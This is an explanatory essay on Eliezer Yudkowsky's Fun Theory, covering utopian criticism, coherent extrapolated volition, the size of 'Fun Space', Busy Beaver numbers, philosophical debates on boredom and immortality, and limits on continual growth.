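# Fun Theory and the Structure of a Good Future

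## Three ways to aim at a good future

Fun Theory is an account of what would keep a very long and very capable life worth living. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out most of it in blog essays published between 16 December 2008 and 26 January 2009, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Fun Theory*. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 essays, including a short story about a failed utopia. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote the essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and they later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009.

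Yudkowsky proposed conditions that a future must meet for people to want to live in it. Life there should offer new things to learn, real difficulty, room to grow and control over one's own course. He did not specify what people would do all day. Earlier writers on ideal societies mostly had, while Yudkowsky himself had argued in 2004 for leaving the whole question of what a good future looks like to a later process. Fun Theory falls between these two approaches, and it is not obvious that this middle position is tenable.

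### Orwell's complaint and the fear of boredom

George Orwell, writing in *Tribune* under the pseudonym John Freeman (1943), described what goes wrong with filled-in utopias. H. G. Wells had imagined a world free of war, poverty, disease and superstition. Orwell grants that everybody wants to be rid of those things, but doubts that anybody wants to live in the hygienic garden suburb Wells put in their place. He finds William Morris's *News from Nowhere* melancholy. Even Jonathan Swift, who attacked human society so well in *Gulliver's Travels*, could not make the Houyhnhnms attractive. These rational horses, whom Swift admired, avoid both quarrels and passion, and seem almost glad to die. Orwell adds that preachers can terrify a congregation with hell, but fall back on gold and hymns when they describe heaven.

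Orwell argues that people can describe happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, seem happy at Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. If they feasted every day, the scene would lose its effect. Orwell compares the typical utopian writer to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. This would also explain why ideas of paradise change from age to age. People who knew only overwork and poverty pictured endless rest and streets of gold.

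Orwell's evidence supports a claim about books, and a place that is dull to read about could still be good to live in. But many writers have failed to make a utopia appealing, including very good ones. In *The English Utopia*, the historian A. L. Morton (1952) saw the same trouble in Wells's career, and took how many utopias Wells wrote as a sign that none of them had convinced Wells himself. Yudkowsky (2009) later turned Orwell's diagnosis into a rule in *31 Laws of Fun*, advising anyone who imagines a better world to picture a typical day for a person who has already got used to it. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but two months later that life may not be much fun.

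The boredom objection is more serious because, if it is right, life in a utopia would be dull however well writers described it. Opponents of life extension and of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) often argue that a person who lived for thousands of years would run out of worthwhile things to do. LessWrong Wiki gives two versions of the objection. In one, people make themselves so intelligent that every challenge known today bores them. In the other, superhuman machines take care of every need and leave people no challenges.

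### Blueprint, deferral and constraint

A *blueprint* describes a good future by saying what its people do, what they value and how they organise themselves. It is useful because readers can inspect it and object to it. But it reflects its author's own deprivations, as the peasant's heaven does, and it leaves no room for anything people learn after the author finishes it.

*Full deferral* means leaving every question about the good future to a later process, such as idealised reflection. This protects later generations from present mistakes, but it gives people no picture of the future to hope for and no standard for checking what the process produces.

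A *structural constraint* is a condition on the form of lives or societies that many different activities could satisfy, such as "Life should keep teaching people things." By contrast, "People should study mathematics" specifies part of the *content* of a life, which means a particular activity, relationship, belief or institution. Structural constraints can also apply to a whole society and how it makes its choices, as in the philosopher William MacAskill's idea of *viatopia*, a state that is not itself ideal but from which society can steer towards a very good future.

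Orwell partly accepted this option. He thought that humanity could know the general direction in which it must move, but that nobody should try to predict the details. He suggested that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness at most a by-product. He wanted brotherhood as a first step and was content not to know where people would go from there. He said little about what would keep a peaceful, well-fed world interesting, which is the question Yudkowsky's essays address.

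### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most developed proposal for deferral is Yudkowsky's own. He expected that someone would eventually build an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world, and he wanted to know what its builders should tell it to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), usually abbreviated CEV, proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions for deciding.

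Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for A, but in a plain sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would choose after certain changes, such as knowing more and thinking faster or for longer. The extra thinking would let Fred notice simpler ways to get what he wants.

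Fred would also be more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose he wants to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting others. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, since a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". The AI would model them influencing one another, because people don't form their values alone.

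The AI uses three measures to judge how far to trust an extrapolated wish. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

"Coherent" refers to combining billions of such volitions. They cohere on a point when many of them strongly agree, each is fairly clear and predictable, and there is no strong disagreement. For Yudkowsky, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular outcome, so that the wishes of very distant future selves would serve mainly as warnings. If the volitions were too chaotic to read, the AI was to leave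 the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists that possibility among the proposal's main problems, along with the great difficulty of building such a system.

Yudkowsky declined to say what kind of world CEV would produce, partly because of its purpose. He meant it as an "initial dynamic", a procedure for finding out what humanity wants, which may then replace itself with something else. He treated designing a "Nice Place to Live" as a separate task and sketched one design, a small set of background rules that would be the same for everyone and that people could learn and understand in reasonable time. He left these rules out of CEV because they were guesses, made the system more complicated and would be harder to remove later than to add. He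 had confused the two purposes in his first draft, noticed two days later, and left the confusion visible in the published text. On reflection, he also moved his rules about how much agreement each kind of action needs from the core proposal into the sketch.

He also distrusted his own moral judgment and everybody else's. When a correspondent worried that a majority might override individual rights, Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights, saying that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong. He thought an American of 1800 would recoil from some of the real improvements in the America of 2000, and he saw no reason to think that people today would judge their own future any better. His last reason was practical: speculating about the output was fun, and it drew people away from the technical work. On his circle's mailing list, he set a fee for such speculation, from $10 for 48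 hours of argument to $1,000 for an unlimited pass.

Others later defended the proposal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) recommended building a system that discovers which goals people would want on reflection, instead of programming any specific moral theory into a machine.

CEV still does not defer everything. Yudkowsky wrote that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. Such a judge would need some idea of what a bad outcome looks like, and for this the 2004 paper relies only on the judge's own good sense. A judge might also want a short list of structural conditions.

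### The swap test

Yudkowsky already favoured the word "structure" in 2004, when he told readers to look to structure and not content. He meant the structure of the AI's decision procedure. Fun Theory concerns the structure of lives, where the line between structure and content is harder to draw. To test whether a condition is structural, one can take a described life or society and replace its activities with quite different ones. If people could still meet the condition, it is structural. If the replacement itself rules the condition out, it is about content.

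In one imagined society, people spend their lives climbing mountains, choosing their own routes, attempting harder ones as they improve, and sometimes failing. In a second, people work on unsolved problems in mathematics in the same way. In a third, everyone has taken a drug that produces intense, permanent contentment without side effects, and they lie still and want nothing.

| Condition | Mountaineers | Mathematicians | Permanent bliss | Kind of condition |
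|---|---|---|---|---|
| People climb | Yes | No | No | Content |
| People feel good | Can | Can | Always | Structural |
| Success takes effort and may not come | Yes | Yes | No | Structural |
| Life keeps teaching people things | Can | Can | No | Structural |
| People become more capable | Can | Can | No | Structural |
| People steer their own lives | Yes | Yes | Not after the first dose | Structural |
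| Life fully engages body and senses | Yes | Not at a desk | No | In between |

Feeling good survives the swap, since people can enjoy almost anything, but the drugged society meets that condition best of all. To be useful, a structural condition must therefore also exclude something. Effort, learning, growth and control meet both requirements, since they admit the climbers and the mathematicians but exclude the drugged society. "People should live well" survives every swap only because it excludes nothing until someone explains what living well is.

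The row about body and senses comes from one of Yudkowsky's own laws. It shows that lives can meet the test to different degrees, because the condition allows many kinds of life but favours some of them. Mathematicians in a windowless office would fail it. But Yudkowsky allows for a world in which people have changed their brains and bodies so that different challenges engage them fully, and mathematicians changed in that way could pass.

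The kind of activity that fills a life does not determine whether the life passes the test, either. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, complains about a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who alters his own mind to enjoy carving table legs, and carves 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky allows that one might learn something from the first leg, but hardly anything from the rest. A reader commenting on *Complex Novelty* replied that solving the umpteenth irrelevant mathematical problem seems no better. That is fair and consistent with the test, because mathematicians who only worked through routine variations would fail the learning condition too.

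A harder objection came from an early commenter on Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), who pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. For example, a climber might love one hill and never want another. The novelty condition counts against that life, even though the climber has no complaint. Passing the swap test shows that a condition leaves room for many activities, but it doesn't show that everyone has reason to accept the condition.

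The case against permanent bliss has the same weakness. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *High Challenge* that in a race it matters that the other runners are real, that you might lose, and that you run by your own skill and will. He gives no proof that these things should matter if a drug feels better, but says that he would not prefer to be a passive experiencer and does not wish to become a "happy blob". Many people will agree with him, but another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason to refuse bliss once people had met their duties to prevent suffering elsewhere.

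### What would make the middle stable

One way to criticize these constraints is to ask what their terms mean, such as what counts as learning something new or as a challenge that is really one's own. Each answer makes the constraint more exact and may exclude more lives. If defining a constraint takes a list of approved pursuits, it has become a blueprint.

A critic can also ask what gives the conditions their authority. According to LessWrong Wiki, Fun Theory's arguments rest on asking readers whether, on reflection, they would want this for themselves and for others. The critic can then propose skipping the conditions and waiting for the reflection. If Yudkowsky offers only a forecast of what reflection will conclude, then the authority comes from reflection, and his position has become full deferral plus some guesses.

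A middle path is *stable* if it doesn't turn into either of these when pressed. Its defenders would have to state its conditions clearly enough to exclude the drugged society but allow the climbers, the mathematicians, and ways of life that nobody has thought of yet. They would also need a reason to hold people to those conditions before reflection has finished, while accepting that reflection might one day overturn them.

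## Novelty and challenge, 2002 to January 2009

Yudkowsky worked out an answer to the boredom objection years before the blog essays. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) he asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. The "singularity" is the expected arrival of minds smarter than any human. He was thinking of people who might live for a million years, raise their own intelligence and rewrite their own emotions. He has since marked the essay as obsolete, but it already contains most of his later argument about novelty, along with a weakness he admitted.

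### A kind of fun that doesn't run out

Yudkowsky's candidate for lasting fun was solving complex new problems that break down into subproblems and then into smaller ones. He proposed that fun would never run out for people who kept up "emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of genuinely novel problems". The expanding supply of problems would prevent repetition, and emotional involvement answers the separate worry that nobody could care about abstract puzzles for a million years.

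Yudkowsky used food to explain emotional involvement. People like fat because it helped their ancestors survive. Tastes, smells and textures combine into far more meals than there are basic tastes, but the number of meals is still finite, and someone who lived long enough would get through them all. Rewiring the pleasure of eating to some alien sense would not help if that sense were no richer than taste. So Yudkowsky wanted to attach human drives to an endless supply of problems. He also wanted the drive to reward the work along the way, as eating gives pleasure in the smelling and chewing and not just in one burst proportional to the calories. He added that the drive should not reward subtasks drawn from a small fixed set, because people would then repeat them blindly.

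The weakness is that the choice of drives is still arbitrary. Yudkowsky conceded that a drive to solve Rubik's Cubes instead of eating has no deeper justification when viewed from far enough away. He argued that human appetites are already both arbitrary and repetitive, so the new drives would at least be an improvement. He thought nobody could yet know whether the arbitrariness problem had a solution. He also acknowledged that an objective morality, if there was one, might have nothing to do with fun, which would make his essay irrelevant.

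He was inconsistent about the strength of his claim. Early in the essay he called his condition sufficient and allowed for other kinds of fun, but later he called it necessary and sufficient. If it is only sufficient, he has answered the boredom objection by describing one long life that would not be boring, without criticizing people who live differently. If it is also necessary, every very long life without new problems has something wrong with it. The 2002 argument supports only the weaker claim, because describing one good arrangement does not rule out others.

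Some feelings were harder to keep in a safe world. If nobody is ever in danger, nobody can save the life of a person they love. Yudkowsky reasoned that you can only help someone who badly wants something they can't get alone, and he imagined helping a partner conquer a kingdom in the online game EverQuest. But the help means little unless failure would make the partner unhappy. Either some unhappiness has to remain, or people have to adjust their emotions so that giving a large benefit feels as good as preventing a disaster. He considered a compromise in which the partner would be unhappy about the kingdom only if she would one day be able to conquer it. He didn't know whether a better world should contain "managed unhappiness".

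### Better work in place of no work

By December 2008 Yudkowsky had an answer to the worry about objective morality. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a LessWrong summary of his 17 December essay, human values have no supernatural source, so people can reasonably try to work out what they want, and no outside authority has ruled that the future must not be fun. The summary also warns that people often believe they should enjoy activities that they don't enjoy. Asking them what they would like is therefore not enough.

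Two days later, in *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky took up the old prediction that machines will do all the work. People would then play computer games, but games take effort, so someone would write a program to help with the hard parts. If the point of a game were to collect gold and experience points, an easier game would always be better, and the process would end with a person staring forever at a screen that announces victory. He concluded that people should want to get rid of low-quality work to make room for high-quality work.

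He described the underlying distinction as one between "3D" and "4D" goals. A 3D goal is about the state of the world at one moment, and people are finished once they reach it. A 4D goal is about a stretch of history, including how people got from one state to the next. Curing cancer is a 3D goal. Someone who has worked on a cure for twenty years, and has learned and made friends along the way, should still buy a finished cure from an alien for thirty dollars, because one patient's suffering outweighs the researcher's enjoyment. But a civilisation will eventually achieve its 3D goals, so for the long run it needs goals that are good to pursue as well as to reach.

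A commenter on the essay doubted that the distinction matters, because the brain stores memories physically, so the state of the world at the end of a journey already includes the memory of having made it. The reply must be that memories can be false. If one person wins a race and another wakes with an implanted memory of winning it, their brains could be in the same state even though only one of them ran. Yudkowsky holds that the running matters, which commits him to valuing things that a person can't verify from their own experience. He accepts this, and says that it can matter to him whether the person he loves is real even if he would never find out.

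Psychologists have studied a related claim about challenge in research on *flow*, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. People are supposed to experience flow when a task's difficulty matches their skill, boredom when the task is too easy, and anxiety when it is too hard. Carlton Fong, Diana Zaleski and Jennifer Kay Leach (2015) pooled 28 studies in *The Challenge–Skill Balance and Antecedents of Flow* and found a moderate association between flow and the balance of challenge and skill. Clear goals and a sense of control were also among the strongest predictors of flow.

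This supports Yudkowsky's view that people don't do best when everything is easy. It gives less support to his demand for novelty, because a bowler can be well matched to bowling for decades. Studies of students, workers and athletes also can't show what would absorb someone for ten thousand years. Comments on *High Challenge* from two players of the online game World of Warcraft show how interest in the same game can last or fade. One had spent over 1,000 hours on the game in three years, and attributed its appeal to clear goals, visible progress and small, regular rewards. The other quit after a year, partly because the game took too much time and partly because what passed for progress no longer appealed.

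### Fun Space

*Complex Novelty*, published on 20 December 2008, is about whether challenges could stay new for long enough. It begins with Peer, the carver of table legs in *Permutation City*, who is a human mind running on a computer. Table legs are only his latest passion. He had earlier studied the brain for sixty-seven years, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness, then written over three hundred comic operas, and then contributed new results to group theory, a branch of algebra. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that Peer has run out of things worth doing and has only table legs left.

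A commenter pointed out that the novel needn't mean this, and the passage Yudkowsky quotes supports the commenter. A supervising program, which Egan calls an exoself, imposes new vocations on Peer at random intervals, so the table legs may have followed the mathematics by chance. Even so, Yudkowsky uses the passage to raise a good question about how large *Fun Space* is. Fun Space is the set of problems and experiences that are neither trivial nor impossible for a given mind and that it could still learn from.

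The Rubik's Cube shows why the question is hard. A person who has never seen anything like it can learn several deep ideas by solving it. One is the *operator*, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves nearly everything else alone. Another is *parity*, which explains why some arrangements are impossible to reach. (Yudkowsky met these ideas as a child, when he spent months trying to solve a Cube that someone had taken apart and reassembled in an unsolvable position.) A second scrambled Cube may still be difficult, but the person will learn less from it. A larger or four-dimensional Cube probably involves no new idea as basic as parity.

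Learning is fun, but it also reduces the fun left to have. An insight is valuable because it makes many later problems easier, but there is then less to learn from them. Greater intelligence seems to make this worse, because smarter minds learn faster and generalise further, so they should run out of fun sooner. A chimpanzee can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a person within minutes. By this reasoning, Peer would do best to make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge.

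Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee can't understand the Cube at all. As a mind improves, some problems become too easy and drop out of Fun Space, while others go from impossible to very difficult and enter it. Insights also build on each other, and he thinks solving the Cube makes it easier to invent group theory. He compares the ways chimpanzees and humans have fun and judges that humans gained far more than they lost.

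Yudkowsky then asks how fast Fun Space would have to grow. A mind of size N can represent 2^N problems, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. Most of these problems are trivial, hopeless or repeats, so Fun Space must be much smaller. He supposes, as a deliberately low guess, that it grows only as N².

| Size of mind, N | N² | 2^N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
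| 40 | 1,600 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

Doubling N multiplies N² by four, since (2N)² = 4N², but it squares 2^N, since 2^(2N) = (2^N)². Yudkowsky argues that even the slower-growing column would give people more fun than they could handle before they wanted to move on to a larger mind.

The slow column is less reassuring than he suggests, because a larger mind also gets through its problems faster. Suppose Fun Space grows as N² and the speed of using it up grows as N^k. The time it lasts is then proportional to N² divided by N^k. Doubling the mind doubles that time if k is 1, leaves it unchanged if k is 2, and halves it if k is 3. Nobody knows k, but it may not be small, because one deep insight can use up many problems at once. Exponential growth in Fun Space would avoid this problem, since 2^N eventually exceeds any fixed power of N. Yudkowsky suggested such growth in 2002, based on the step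 from apes to humans, but said he lacked the mathematics to show it. In 2008 he claimed only that the growth is faster than linear. The evidence in both essays is a single comparison between species.

The absolute numbers could still be enormous. If N were the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion, N² would be roughly 7 × 10²¹. At one problem a second, that many problems would last more than 200 trillion years. But nobody has a reason to think there is one interesting problem for each pair of neurons.

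The argument also depends on larger minds being able to understand things that smaller ones can't. Yudkowsky believes that they can and that there is no upper limit. He says that Egan seems to believe the opposite, that humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, a larger mind only solves the same kinds of problems faster. Fun Space would then shrink as minds grew, and they would end up with pursuits like Peer's table legs.

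Another commenter on the essay argued that if people could one day copy an insight directly from one brain to another, learning it the slow way would be a kind of pretence, and only an insight new to everybody would count as a discovery. Everyone would then share one stock of problems, whereas today each person can discover parity for themselves. Yudkowsky's estimate is for a single mind and doesn't cover this case.

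### The Busy Beaver argument

Fun Space would also collapse if deep insights could run out. People might learn every idea as deep as parity, move on to shallower ones, and end up delighting in the fact that 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky used the theory of computation to argue that deep insights don't run out.

A *Turing machine* is a very simple computer with a tape of cells and a fixed number of internal states. At each step it reads a cell, writes a symbol, moves one cell along and may change state. Some machines eventually stop, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine with two symbols can take before stopping, starting from a blank tape.

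No single program can compute all of these numbers. If one could, it could also determine whether any n-state machine ever stops, by running the machine for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this for every machine, so no finite set of rules can predict what all the machines will do. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest an endless sequence of insights, each learnable in principle, that no summary of the earlier ones could replace.

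He called arguments of this kind dangerous to use in debate, and thought this one pointed in the right direction, but only inconclusively and by loose analogy. He noted that it needs infinite time, which physics may not provide. He also expected readers to object that nobody would find it an adventure to study slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time. He replied that novelty is only one of the things missing from Peer's life.

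Yudkowsky gave the first four Busy Beaver values as 1, 6, 21 and 107, and said the fifth was believed to be 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that it is, using Coq, a program that checks proofs. Their proof lists 181,385,789 five-state machines and shows whether each one stops. The fifth value was the first new one to be proved in over 40 years.

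For the sixth value Yudkowsky quoted a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹, the record set in December 2007. By 2022, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), the bound was so large that writing one digit on every atom in the universe would cover only a negligible fraction of it. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised it twice in nine days. Bounds this large are expressed as towers of powers. A tower of three tens, for example, is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The 2022 record is a tower of about fifteen tens. In the current record, from 2025, the number of tens is itself a tower, and the height of that second tower is a tower of about eight tens.

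The exact sixth value is still unknown. bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online collaboration behind the five-state proof, listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. At least one of them, Antihydra, stops only if a particular sequence of numbers behaves in a certain way. Whether it does is a question similar to the Collatz problem, which asks what happens when one repeats a simple arithmetical rule indefinitely. Such questions are generally very hard.

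These results correct Yudkowsky's statement that nobody could ever be certain, after a finite time, of having found the champion for a given number of states. That is true of someone who only watches the machines run, but people can prove results about particular cases, and had already done so for one to four states when he wrote. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every number of states.

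The results also give mixed support to his analogy. Antihydra shows that a machine with only six states can pose a problem that resists the known methods, as he would have hoped. But a computer could check the 181 million five-state cases one after another, which suggests that there was nothing separate to learn from most of them. Even the hard cases come in groups. bbchallenge lists nine machines that pose Collatz-like problems and almost certainly never stop, and describes seven of them as variants of Antihydra or of another machine called Space Needle. The theorem guarantees that surprises never end, but not that they are frequent, deep, or worth a person's time. One reader of *Complex Novelty* asked what use it would be to solve BB(254), and found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than permanent bliss.

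### Which repetitions should bore people

In *In Praise of Boredom*, posted on 18 January 2009, Yudkowsky named boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thought that a future without any one of them would lose most of its value. He defined something as new, roughly, if it contains an element that a person can learn and that their earlier insights don't cover. By this definition, playing the same level of a video game forever is repetition, even if the colours of the pixels change slightly each time.

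Taken literally, the definition would count breathing as boring, since it teaches nobody anything. Yudkowsky therefore exempts two kinds of repetition. The first is repetition at the lowest level, such as breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics. There are so few ways to do these things that people couldn't avoid repeating them, and everything more interesting depends on them. He had made this exemption in 2002, when he remarked that the visual part of the brain doesn't get tired of processing images.

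The other kind is at the highest level, where a stable habit still leaves room for an immense range of activities and is part of who a person is. His examples are thinking, caring about other minds and changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. A physicist who got bored with following the evidence and decided to believe whatever anonymous strangers posted online would not have found a worthwhile kind of novelty. Novelty belongs between these two levels.

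Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a conscious chess computer. Every game seems different, with new opponents and strategies, and the computer is content. Then it gains the ability to watch its own program, and sees the same code evaluate positions and sort moves over and over. He admitted to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence completely would bore him in the same way. He didn't expect this to happen, since he already understood the general method of learning from evidence and hadn't become bored with learning. A mind that could edit itself could also keep itself from getting bored with its own workings.

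One reader thought a single exemption was enough, because people don't get bored with things they do without much attention and for the sake of something else, such as breathing or jumping in a Super Mario game. Driving is complicated and not at the lowest level, yet drivers often don't notice they are doing it. The reader's account is probably a better description of how boredom works now, and Yudkowsky conceded that the current emotion responds to cruder signals than his principle uses. He was describing how boredom *should* work in the long run, so the exemptions are value judgments, and two people could draw the middle level in different places.

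Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, gave the idea of learnable novelty a mathematical form. His *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010) describes an agent that keeps a record of what it has observed and uses a program to compress the record by finding patterns in it. Learning improves the compression, and the agent's curiosity reward is the number of bits by which this improvement shortens the compressed record.

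Suppose a record of Cube moves takes 10,000 bits, and 7,000 after the agent discovers parity. The reward is the 3,000 bits saved. Random static on a screen takes 10,000 bits before and after the agent studies it, because it contains no pattern to find, so the reward is zero. Something the agent already understands might take 500 bits before and after, so its reward is also zero. The formula reproduces Yudkowsky's borderland between the trivial and the impossible, and it explains why a second Cube is less exciting than the first. But it doesn't measure whether what the agent learned was worth learning, only how much it learned. The reward also depends on what the agent already knows and how it compresses, so the formula needs its own *sameness rule*, a decision about which experiences count as the same.

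### Boredom as a human value

Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent need not have anything like boredom. An agent that always uses the best method it knows will never find a better one, so it has to explore from time to time. But boredom is only one way of exploring, and an ideal agent could use others. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would devote a lot of thought to better ways of gathering resources and making paperclips. As improvements became smaller and rarer, it would think less and manufacture more. Eventually it would use the best known method over and over, because its goals would give it no reason to do anything else.

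Schmidhuber's design fits this picture because the designer adds the curiosity reward as a separate term to any other rewards the agent has. Evolution may have given humans boredom because it made them explore usefully, but Yudkowsky says that people now value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex when they use birth control. Aliens without this value might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had found, perhaps while unconscious machines searched for a better one, and this would not be a mistake by their own standards.

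That partly settles the arbitrariness problem of 2002. The value of novelty no longer needs a justification that would persuade every possible mind, because novelty only has to be something humans care about. But Robin Hanson doubted that most humans share Yudkowsky's kind of boredom.

### Williams and Fischer on immortality

Philosophers had been arguing for decades about whether an endless life would be boring. The best-known case for death is Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342 years old because an elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. Bored, cold and indifferent to everything, she refuses another dose and dies.

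Williams starts from the desires that give a person a reason to go on living, which he calls *categorical*. Wanting to finish a book or raise a child can be one of them, but wanting to eat usually isn't, since people want food on the assumption that they will be alive. He argues that an immortal person would face a dilemma. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen to her and make sense to someone of that character will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, she may escape boredom, but it becomes unclear why she should now want a later life that would serve aims she doesn't have. He also doubts that endless intellectual inquiry would solve the problem, because people find inquiry fulfilling as part of a wider life, and it might not fulfil someone who could do nothing else.

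Yudkowsky imagines people who change, growing more intelligent and leaving old challenges behind before they have explored more than a tiny fraction of them. The exemption for the highest level gives him a partial reply to Williams, though he doesn't present it as one. If a person goes on thinking, following evidence and caring about other minds while nearly everything else in her life changes, her present self has some reason to care about her later self. Whether that reason is enough depends on how much of her character lies at the highest level. Elina Makropulos, for example, might not feel that much of her had survived if she kept only her respect for evidence.

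John Martin Fischer challenged the other half of the dilemma in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can overcome her fear of heights has no reason to climb it again. But people return to good food, sex, music and prayer throughout their lives without enjoying them less each time. They would get sick of any of these if they did nothing else, but Fischer claims that a person could enjoy a varied mixture forever, with enough time between repetitions. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* made much the same point about eating strawberries every six months, and said that interest regenerates.

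If Fischer is right, the boredom objection fails even if Fun Space is small. A person with unchanging abilities could rotate through old pleasures for a million years and not get bored, without needing harder problems or a larger mind. Nobody has lived long enough to test this, and interest that recovers over six months might not recover ten thousand times. Still, Fischer's view counts against the strong version of Yudkowsky's 2002 condition, because it describes another way to keep fun from running out. Yudkowsky can still say, as he did of Peer, that a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time", but he would then be claiming that the person's life lacks something even though she enjoys it, rather than predicting that she will be bored.

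## Growth, and how long it can last

Fischer's immortal could enjoy the same pleasures forever without any of them getting better. In an essay of 11 January 2009, Yudkowsky instead imagined people whose lives have to improve every year to stay worth living, and estimated how soon they would exhaust the universe's resources.

He began with the *hedonic treadmill*, people's tendency to get used to an improvement until it no longer makes them happier. *[SEQ RERUN] Continuous Improvement*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, gives the example of a new sports car that seems less wonderful after a month. We would expect evolution to produce this tendency, since an organism content with its food and offspring will usually leave fewer descendants than one that keeps trying for more. To stay ahead of it, a person would have to reach each new improvement before getting used to the last one.

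Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the improvement might have to be a percentage rather than a fixed amount. One is Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change only if it is a large enough fraction of what was there before. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 204 grams to notice a change from 200. The other is that a larger brain lays down larger memories, so it needs more new storage each year than a smaller one. More efficient storage could slow this growth, but Yudkowsky thought the brain would still grow exponentially, by some percentage each year.

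### Two per cent a year

Suppose that the value of a life grows as the cube of brain size, so that a brain twice as large supports eight times as much value. Suppose also that people demand 2 per cent more value every year. After *t* years the value must be 1.02^t times what it was at the start. Brain size must have grown by the cube root of that, 1.02^(t/3), which is about 0.66 per cent a year. The time *T* in which the brain grows tenfold follows from

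1.02^(T/3) = 10, so T = 3 × ln 10 / ln 1.02 ≈ 3 × 2.3026 / 0.0198 ≈ 349 years.

The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, which Yudkowsky took to allow 80 tenfold increases. At 349 years each, these would take about 28,000 years.

This figure needs two corrections that Yudkowsky did not make. First, 80 steps would take a brain from one atom to the whole universe, but a human brain already contains about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 steps, or about 19,000 years.

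Second, nobody can collect atoms faster than light travels. The volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. After about 450 years of expansion at light speed, that volume would be growing by less than 0.66 per cent a year, more slowly than the brain. The Milky Way has very roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. A brain on this schedule would need all of them after 42 steps, or less than 15,000 years, but a signal from Earth takes about 26,000 years to reach even the centre of the galaxy. The limit is therefore below 15,000 years, even for one person with no neighbours.

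The same method works for other rates. The table ignores the speed of light, so its figures are upper limits.

| Improvement demanded each year | Years available if value is proportional to brain size | Years available if value grows as the cube of brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300 | 3,900 |
| 2% | 6,300 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| 0.1% | 124,000 | 373,000 |

Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the length of life, while extra resources hardly help. In the 2 per cent case with cubic value, a second observable universe would add only about 105 years. Yudkowsky noted that dividing the resources among a tenth as many people would give each just 350 more years.

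"Life should keep getting better" and "Life should be able to go on for a very long time" are both structural constraints, since neither specifies what anyone does all day. They conflict, because a life that improves quickly enough can't last very long. Yudkowsky saw the conflict and left open what rate of improvement people should demand. He hoped that physics would turn out to be incomplete in a way that allowed life without end, but did not count on it.

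### Getting more value from each atom

The conflict would disappear if value could grow without more matter. Hanson observed that money invested at 2 per cent a year for 12,000 years would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe doesn't contain that many atoms, and Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting the economic value of an atom.

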